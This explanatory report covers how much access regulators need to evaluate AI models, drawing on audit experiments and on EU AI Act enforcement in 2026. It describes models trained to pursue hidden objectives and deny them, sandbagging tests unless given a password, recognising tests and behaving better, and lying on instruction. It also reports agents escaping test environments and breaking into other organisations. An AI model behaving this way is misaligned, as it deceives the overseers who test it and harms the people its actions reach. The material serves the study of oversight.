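Volkswagen said that 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models from Volkswagen and other makers on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. On average they emitted more than six times the limit. Many makers said that their cars reduced emission controls to protect the engine, which European law allowed in some circumstances.

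EU officials were already working on a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars, got most of its European data from members of the working group responsible for the test. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a road test with portable instruments, and two years later the rule covered all new cars. The EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then tightened this to about 1.4 times.

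A second reform dealt with weak enforcement. A national authority in any EU country can approve a car for sale across the EU, and a maker can choose where to apply. Previously, the other countries and the Commission could do little if that authority was lenient. Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. National authorities must also check a minimum number of cars already on the market.

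The road test seems to have worked. Roadside sensors have measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under it than from those approved shortly before. The laboratory limit stayed the same, so it can't explain the improvement. Better technology made the lower emissions possible, but carmakers had much less reason to use it fully when their cars only had to pass in the laboratory. The road test still covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car may pollute more outside them.

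The effect of the Commission's new powers is harder to judge, because they can't account for the early fall in emissions, which came in cars designed before September 2020. The powers may still encourage national authorities to act, and recalls do need a second check. Germany's authority approved a software update to remove Volkswagen's test detector, but the updated cars ran their exhaust recirculation at full strength only between 15 and 33 °C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature limit was also a defeat device, and that makers could not justify a defeat device that operated for most of the year.

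## Experiments on how much access an evaluator of AI models needs

Several experiments since 2025 have tried to measure how much an evaluator loses by relying on black-box tests, and the answer depends heavily on what the evaluator is looking for. Researchers exposed Volkswagen with this kind of test, measuring its cars' exhaust on the road without reading any of the software. If AI models worked the same way, a regulator could leave the weights and files with the developer.

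### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho published the broadest comparison so far, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in November 2026. They varied access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. They used probes, small neural networks trained to do one audit task, in place of human auditors. They trained each probe many times with different amounts of each resource and compared the scores.

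At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the stages of its internal calculation, starting with the one nearest the output and working back toward the input. The probes also varied in computing power, meaning their size, from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers.

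One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

Researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a wide gap and penalizing others for one. Each probe got between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from access to internals makes sense because the model's outputs alone determine the gap. An evaluator checking a claim of this kind would do better to ask for more queries than for access to hidden layers.

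In another task, the developer cheated by sometimes answering the evaluator's query with the model's response to a different input. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, with substitute inputs chosen to resemble the real one but produce the opposite answer with similar confidence. Each probe's score, called AUROC, is how often it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

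Probes given only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it still contained details of the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only for probes given more than the final answer.

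The access an evaluator needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues did not match the substitute's confidence to the original's. The substitutes then tended to be borderline cases, and an evaluator could detect them almost every time from the raw score alone. A developer who runs the evaluator's interface could in principle fake the hidden layers too, though they think this would be harder than changing one answer. An evaluator who runs the weights on its own machines, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, avoids this problem.

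### Detecting lies in large models

The remaining task used four real language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and classified whether the reply was a lie. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts.

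Access mattered most here, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe could see. That layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. More transcripts helped a good deal when the probe had no hidden layers, and could sometimes make up for the lack of them. These are the average scores for the largest probes:

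| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Giving an evaluator thirty times as many transcripts from Gemma helped about as much as giving it access to a hidden layer. The extra transcripts helped more than hidden-layer access for Mistral, and much less for Qwen. A regulator that based its access rules on Mistral would ask for too little access from Qwen's developer.

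The probes scored much lower on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. The worst results came from a test in which a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science, and the model chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on this test. A safety evaluator would most want to catch this kind of lie, since a model that hides dangerous knowledge during an evaluation does much the same thing. More access made the probes slightly worse on this test, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original lies.

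These experiments differ greatly from a real audit. The probes were trained on examples with known answers, but nobody can give an evaluator a labeled set of a new model's lies. The experiments also left out things an auditor can do, such as choosing the next question based on the last answer, interviewing engineers and reading memos. In two of the three tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, so those results may not hold for a frontier model. The experiments did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents. Other methods might also get more out of the same resources.

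The study's more useful finding is that one resource can substitute for another in some audits but not in others. A rule that sets the same level of access for every kind of claim will give evaluators more than they need to check some claims and too little to check others.

### Games with hidden behavior

In a more realistic experiment with human teams, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective, which was to earn high marks in training in ways its designers did not intend. They also trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries through an API, the interface developers offer to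 customers, did not, even though it could collect as many answers as it had time for.

The result supports giving evaluators deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, and reading the data may have been enough. With only four teams, skill and luck could also have affected the outcome.

Later games have been harder for the evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied models that hide their abilities during tests, or sandbag. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

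A second group spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and the ability to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. Probes that read the activations did better than black-box methods, but the odd habits caused them to make errors.

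Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct answer from the test in question, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so the evaluators could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. A certifier that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because it can use the score after fine-tuning whatever the reason for the earlier low score. But these models had learned to fail by a simple artificial method, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might be harder to correct. Training on examples from other tests did not work, so an evaluator would need correct answers for each ability it wanted to measure.

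Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

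Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than this. They helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average they made the agent slightly less successful on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool that pushed models toward honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. The agent also often had good evidence but failed to see what it meant. It ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

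Evaluators need more than a public chat window. The best tools required control over the exact text the model received, which a public chat service usually doesn't allow. A law that guaranteed "black-box access" could leave evaluators with the 35.5% version of the test.

*AuditBench* also did not give its agent the training data, which one of the successful teams had in 2025. This may partly explain why the two results differ.

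Black-box testing has missed some hidden behaviors. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models that secretly favored a particular person or organization in certain situations. Five standard techniques found nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of situation would trigger the behavior. Detection rose only modestly once they knew whom the model favored. The FAA had the same problem with MCAS. It could have ordered the right test but did not know what to look for. In such cases, a list of training documents could help an evaluator more than another month of queries.

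### Access levels AL1 to AL3

These experiments mostly varied access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat information and time as just as important as model access. They propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. The levels are based on their reading of the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access.

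| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and the option to turn filters off | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the filters' responses | Activations, fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator sets, and full access to the filters |
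| Information | Hidden instructions, the tools the model can use, risky topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform, and the company's statements about its own tests | The methods behind the company's tests, and detailed settings for tools | The contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and rules on which employees can use the model |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

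The paper calls AL1 black-box access, although it gives evaluators far more access than customers get. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's data as grey-box access, while other authors classify it as white-box.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for significant jumps in ability. AL3 might suit a model with a very large jump if its release depends on the results. Under certification, release always depends on the results, so the same reasoning points toward AL3 for the most capable new models. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. According to the paper, companies could already offer AL2 by using secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets.

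Evaluators have often had much less time than any of the levels would give them, and full access to a company's files is of little use without time to read them. The paper's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to examine (another passage gives the time as one week). In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones, repair a test that breaks, or follow up a strange result.

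A longer period also has drawbacks. The company may have to delay a release and assign staff to help. And it may keep changing the model, so the version it sells differs from the one the evaluators saw. The FAA's rule against altering an aircraft between its inspection and its test flight addresses the same problem.

Charnock and colleagues think that better information or word probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation, but they doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. They give the example of a hidden trigger, which is very hard to find from outside even with the entire training dataset. The manipulation task in the study by Goyal and colleagues supports this doubt, since extra queries did not help a probe that saw only final answers. The lie-detection task in the same study shows that one kind of access can sometimes make up for another.

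### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. By 2025 researchers had shown that frontier models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). Models that mention being tested also tend to refuse harmful requests more often and get better safety scores. This could be partly because the most blatant requests are easy both to recognize as tests and to refuse. But other researchers directly changed the models' internal signal for being tested and found that their willingness to comply with harmful requests changed too.

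The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open-weight models, using 3,000 responses from each to questions from an honesty test. Another AI model judged the responses and flagged some sign of awareness in 0.17% to 6.1% of them, depending on the model tested. Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous, and explicit statements appeared in no more than 0.2% of any model's responses.

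The researchers built a probe from the difference between the models' activations on prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" and on prompts that began "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the probe separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. However, its score correlated only weakly with whether a response mentioned a test (0.19 at most). An evaluator who only reads what a model writes could therefore miss most of the cases in which the model has detected the test.

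The probe is far from a reliable detector, since a score of 0.7 means it would rank about three pairs in ten the wrong way round. It may also be responding partly to differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary chats. Even so, the signal seems to affect what models write. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened it in four of the models, mentions of testing rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

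*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to check detectors meant to catch a model recognizing a test without saying so. Researchers trained a model to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognized a test, and never to mention the test in words. They can then see whether a detector fires on the responses that contain the sign. It is uncertain whether a detector that works on this model would work on one that learned by itself to recognize tests without saying so.

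The rates for small open models may also be a poor guide to frontier models, since awareness of being tested seems to grow with model size. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment in 2026 because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust its own results.

An evaluator with internal access can look for internal signals that a model has detected a test, even when its output doesn't mention one, and can alter those signals to see whether the model's behavior changes. An evaluator with only API access can try to make the tests more realistic but has no independent way to check whether that worked. Records of real use would also help, because the evaluator could compare the model's behavior with customers to its behavior in the test.

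### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a certifier wants to know how often an AI agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. It runs the agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of that result is:

(1 − p)^300

When p is 1%, this is about 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore give a clean record less than one time in twenty, so the certifier can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

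A 1% failure rate would be terrible for a popular product. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, it could delete the wrong files 10,000 times daily. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the certifier needs about 30,000 clean runs. If each takes 30 minutes and 100 can run at once, the test lasts:

30,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 100 = 150 hours

The 30,000 runs would take six and a quarter days of continuous running. An evaluator with five days of access could complete only 24,000, even with no breakdowns or setup time. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300, and the certifier would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 10,000. For this test, computing power and time matter more than access to the model's internals.

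The runs also have to resemble real use. Repeating each of three tasks ten thousand times would teach an evaluator a lot about how the agent handles those tasks, but little about anything else. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does for customers, an assumption that evaluation awareness undermines.

To see how much damage this does, let r be the share of test runs in which the agent recognizes the test and behaves perfectly as a result. In the remaining runs, and in real use, it fails at rate p. The failure rate in the test is then:

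(1 − r) × p

The 30,000 clean runs put a limit of 1 in 10,000 on this product, so the limit on p is 1 in 10,000 divided by (1 − r). That limit is 1 in 5,000 if the agent recognizes half of the tests, and 1 in 1,000 if it recognizes 90% of them. The certifier doesn't know r and can't estimate it from the share of runs in which the agent mentions a test, because models often seem to detect a test without mentioning it. If the agent recognizes every test, it will pass no matter how many runs the certifier does.

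## The European Commission's power to open up a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order an AI company to give the Commission's testers access to a model, including its source code and weights. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranked the enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act among the most far-reaching that any government had claimed over frontier AI. But these are powers to investigate, and a company doesn't need a certificate before it releases a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission therefore has to find grounds for an evaluation, and the model can normally stay on sale in the meantime.

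The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. The strictest duties fall on the developers of models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers, which the Act calls providers, must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. According to PPC Land, models on the market before August 2025 don't come under full enforcement until August 2027.

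### From a request for documents to a fine

The Act sets out five steps, each more forceful than the last:

1. **Documents (Article 91).** The Commission can demand technical documentation, reports on the model and any further information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines.
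2. **Structured dialogue.** Before asking for access to the model, the AI Office may question the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It can skip this step.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints, test the model itself.
4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
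5. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for documents or obstructing an evaluation. Christoph puts the maximum for those offenses at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq applies the full 3% to them and says the lower figures belong to a separate rule on AI systems. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion and 1% more than €3 billion. A company might choose to pay the smaller fine to keep a dangerous secret.

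Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It also needs one of two grounds. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the documents it obtained were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This wording seems to let the AI Office act without an alert.

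Neither ground provides for routine checks. The FAA can test every aircraft before it issues a type certificate, and the EPA saw test results for Volkswagen's diesels every year. The AI Office must first decide that a model deserves a closer look, and it may base that decision on the provider's own documents.

### What the testers can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission published a draft in March and took comments until April 9, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

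When the Commission orders access, it must specify what the provider has to open up, by what technical means and by when. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- **Source code.** A tester can see which filters surround the model and whether the software treats some users differently. A company could, for instance, give the Commission's account stricter filters than its customers get. The code would not show whether the model itself recognizes tests, because a model learns that in training.
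- **Weights.** A tester can fine-tune the model or, by running it on separate machines, be sure that the answers are its own. The regulation speaks of "access" to weights, however, and doesn't settle whether the Commission may take a copy.
- **Hosting infrastructure.** These are the servers and software that run the model. A tester can use them to check that customers get the same version, with the same safeguards. They would also show how well the company isolates its AI agents from the internet, which became an urgent question after several agents escaped in the summer of 2026.
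- **System state.** Testers may inspect and change it while they interact with the model. The regulation doesn't define the term, but it plausibly covers the model's activations. That would let a tester check for evaluation awareness from the inside.

The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", much as nuclear inspectors get the access of regular plant employees. This lets it request whatever the safety staff use, such as a version of the model without refusal training, even if it doesn't know that version exists. But the Commission has to order this access for a particular evaluation, while nuclear inspectors have it as a standing right. An order that used the whole list would give at least as much access to the model as AL3, the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

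The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission's testers do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A company that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspected. Companies also use these logs to notice intruders, so a thief who stole a tester's password would be harder to catch without them. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record, but it would be wise to do so in case the provider later disputes the results.

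It can also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, meaning how quickly the model answers and how much work it can do at once. This sounds like a technical detail but can decide whether a test is possible. The 30,000 half-hour runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 take 150 hours if 100 can run at once. If the provider allows only ten at once, they take:

30,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 10 = 1,500 hours

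That is more than two months of continuous running. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, so the Commission could object to such a limit even if it had not set a figure in advance.

The list does not mention training data. The list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission could also request the data under Article 91, but a provider might dispute how much it has to hand over. Training data may have been what exposed the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, so the Commission should name the data in its orders.

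The Commission's power to interview staff is another weak point. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' employees during investigations. According to Mondaq, that power and the power to inspect premises apply to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own model. Officials investigating a chatbot could therefore question its engineers, but it is less clear whether they could when investigating the underlying model.

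### Who does the testing

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Each expert must declare any interests. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on officials for work may want to please them.

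A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. The Commission could therefore still choose badly, but a strict ban would be impractical. Christoph says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that many of those few learned how by working with the companies. A ban covering contracts with any provider could leave the Commission with experts who had never tested a frontier model.

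The provider can object in writing to an expert, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This high bar is probably sensible, because an AI company would have an incentive to get a demanding evaluator removed. General Dynamics had the same incentive when it got an outspoken test pilot replaced in the Air Force's fighter contest.

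Experts are bound by professional secrecy. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess their security arrangements, and it can dismiss them if those arrangements later fail. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. The provider can see the evidence, but other companies' secrets go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who have agreed to keep them confidential.

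These rules address a reasonable fear that testing will leak a company's secrets. They also make it hard for outsiders to judge the testing. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or any disagreement among its experts. The NRC, by contrast, published its reviewers' dispute over boron in NuScale's reactor.

### Keeping a model off the market

Article 5 of the regulation gives the Commission its closest power to refusing certification. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including one that keeps a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows the provider has broken the Act.

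So if the evidence is inconclusive, the model goes on sale. The Commission must also learn of the danger in time, and its reading of the law makes that harder. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

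This answer would let the Commission act on an escape, but it doesn't easily support evaluating a model that its developer is still testing in private. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to manage risks from development as well as use, so the Commission could argue that a serious escape shows poor risk management. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials were considering such an argument. A court may eventually have to decide how broadly that argument applies.

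### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

The Commission's evaluations are separate from the ones that providers arrange themselves under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. They commit to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The evaluators are supposed to get appropriate access to the model and enough information and time to test it.

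Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation under the AI Act, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate and adversarially test their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. Signatories of the Code have accepted a duty to use external testers. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could try to show that its internal testing is good enough, but the Commission has said it will ask more questions of companies outside the Code.

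The word "appropriate" is a problem because the company decides first what it means. The two sides could disagree in good faith: a provider might believe that a week of queries is appropriate for a minor update and that its weights are too valuable to show anyone, while an evaluator looking for a hidden behavior might believe it needs a month and the training data. Charnock and colleagues devised their three access levels to define the word more precisely.

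When the Commission sends in its own testers, their access must also be "appropriate", but the Commission decides what that means. It could use this power to influence the tests that companies arrange. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission sent companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done, along with its first questions about safety.

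In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone will not be enough, because providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants a public list of such choices that providers would have to explain. Her criticism seems right for certification. A tester with full access to the weights can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but someone still has to decide what rate is too high.

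### Access talks in 2026

The Commission spent much of 2026 asking developers for access to their models. In April Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it, but EU bodies could not. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching the stage of discussing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

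Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in late May, and the two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that one issue was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. Anthropic had reason to want to detect misuse of a powerful hacking tool, and an EU agency had reason not to want a foreign company watching it look for weaknesses in its own networks. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos for a time.

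On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then the Commission had held its legal powers for more than five weeks, but it credited "constructive engagement" for the access to Mythos. The episode shows that a regulator is in a weak position when it has to ask for access, because the company could choose which agency tested the model, which version it tested and when.

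An order under Article 92 would remove most of that choice. But it might not have been enough if the US government had still forbidden Anthropic to share the model abroad. The company would then have had to break either American or European rules, and the Commission could have fined it but could not have made the US government lift the ban.

### Requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by August 26.) About ten companies with the most advanced models, including some from China, had to answer safety questions about the security of their models, their use of external evaluators and how they monitor models after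 release. A larger group got questions about copyright and training data.

The Commission knew little about the escapes. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had broken into three other organizations during tests. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents.

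In early November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, even complete and honest documentation would leave gaps, and the AI Office would have a good argument for an evaluation.

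KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* says the replies arrived on November 24. In December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

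So the Commission had used the first of its five steps but, as far as it had said publicly, had not yet ordered an evaluation of either company's models. Four months is a short time. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. That pace may suit social media better than AI, where a company can release two or three new models before the Commission finishes investigating the first.

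### Staff and secure facilities

The AI Office probably has enough staff to evaluate one or two models thoroughly, but not to do so routinely. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure for the safety unit, over 40 of more than 140 staff, in a reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. That is about four people for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification unit had 45 people and struggled to keep up with that one manufacturer.

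Forkast reports that the AI Office is recruiting 40 more people on contract, though these include lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Money is one obstacle to hiring, and the supply of candidates is another. Researchers quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* said that Europe has few people with the right skills, and that many of them would rather take higher pay in the United States or a job in London or Paris than work in Brussels. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the AI Office still needs staff who can choose the right tests and notice the experts' mistakes.

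Secure facilities are harder to assess. When a journalist asked in May how the EU would protect a model it had been given, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. The Commission has also promised a blueprint for structured access. If it takes a copy of the weights, it will need powerful computers to run the model and strong defenses against foreign intelligence services, because a building that held several companies' best models would be an attractive target. If it tests on the provider's own servers, it avoids both problems but has to trust the provider to set up the access honestly. For now, testing on the provider's servers looks more realistic, and the Commission could use its right to inspect the hosting infrastructure to check for cheating.

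Finland and Estonia have called for the EU to build an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary has proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, who would be involved while companies are still developing and testing their models, according to Bede (2026) in *Tanács Zoltán*. Such a team could see a problem before a model is released, when the Commission says the Act's rules do not yet apply. It would probably need the companies' consent or a change in the law.

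## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Hungary's proposed team of evaluators would probably need AI companies' consent to test models before release. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, already do this kind of testing under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither can stop a release.

### The agreements

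CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That total seems to include models already on the market, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model before release.

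Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government hackers can use methods they would not show a private firm.

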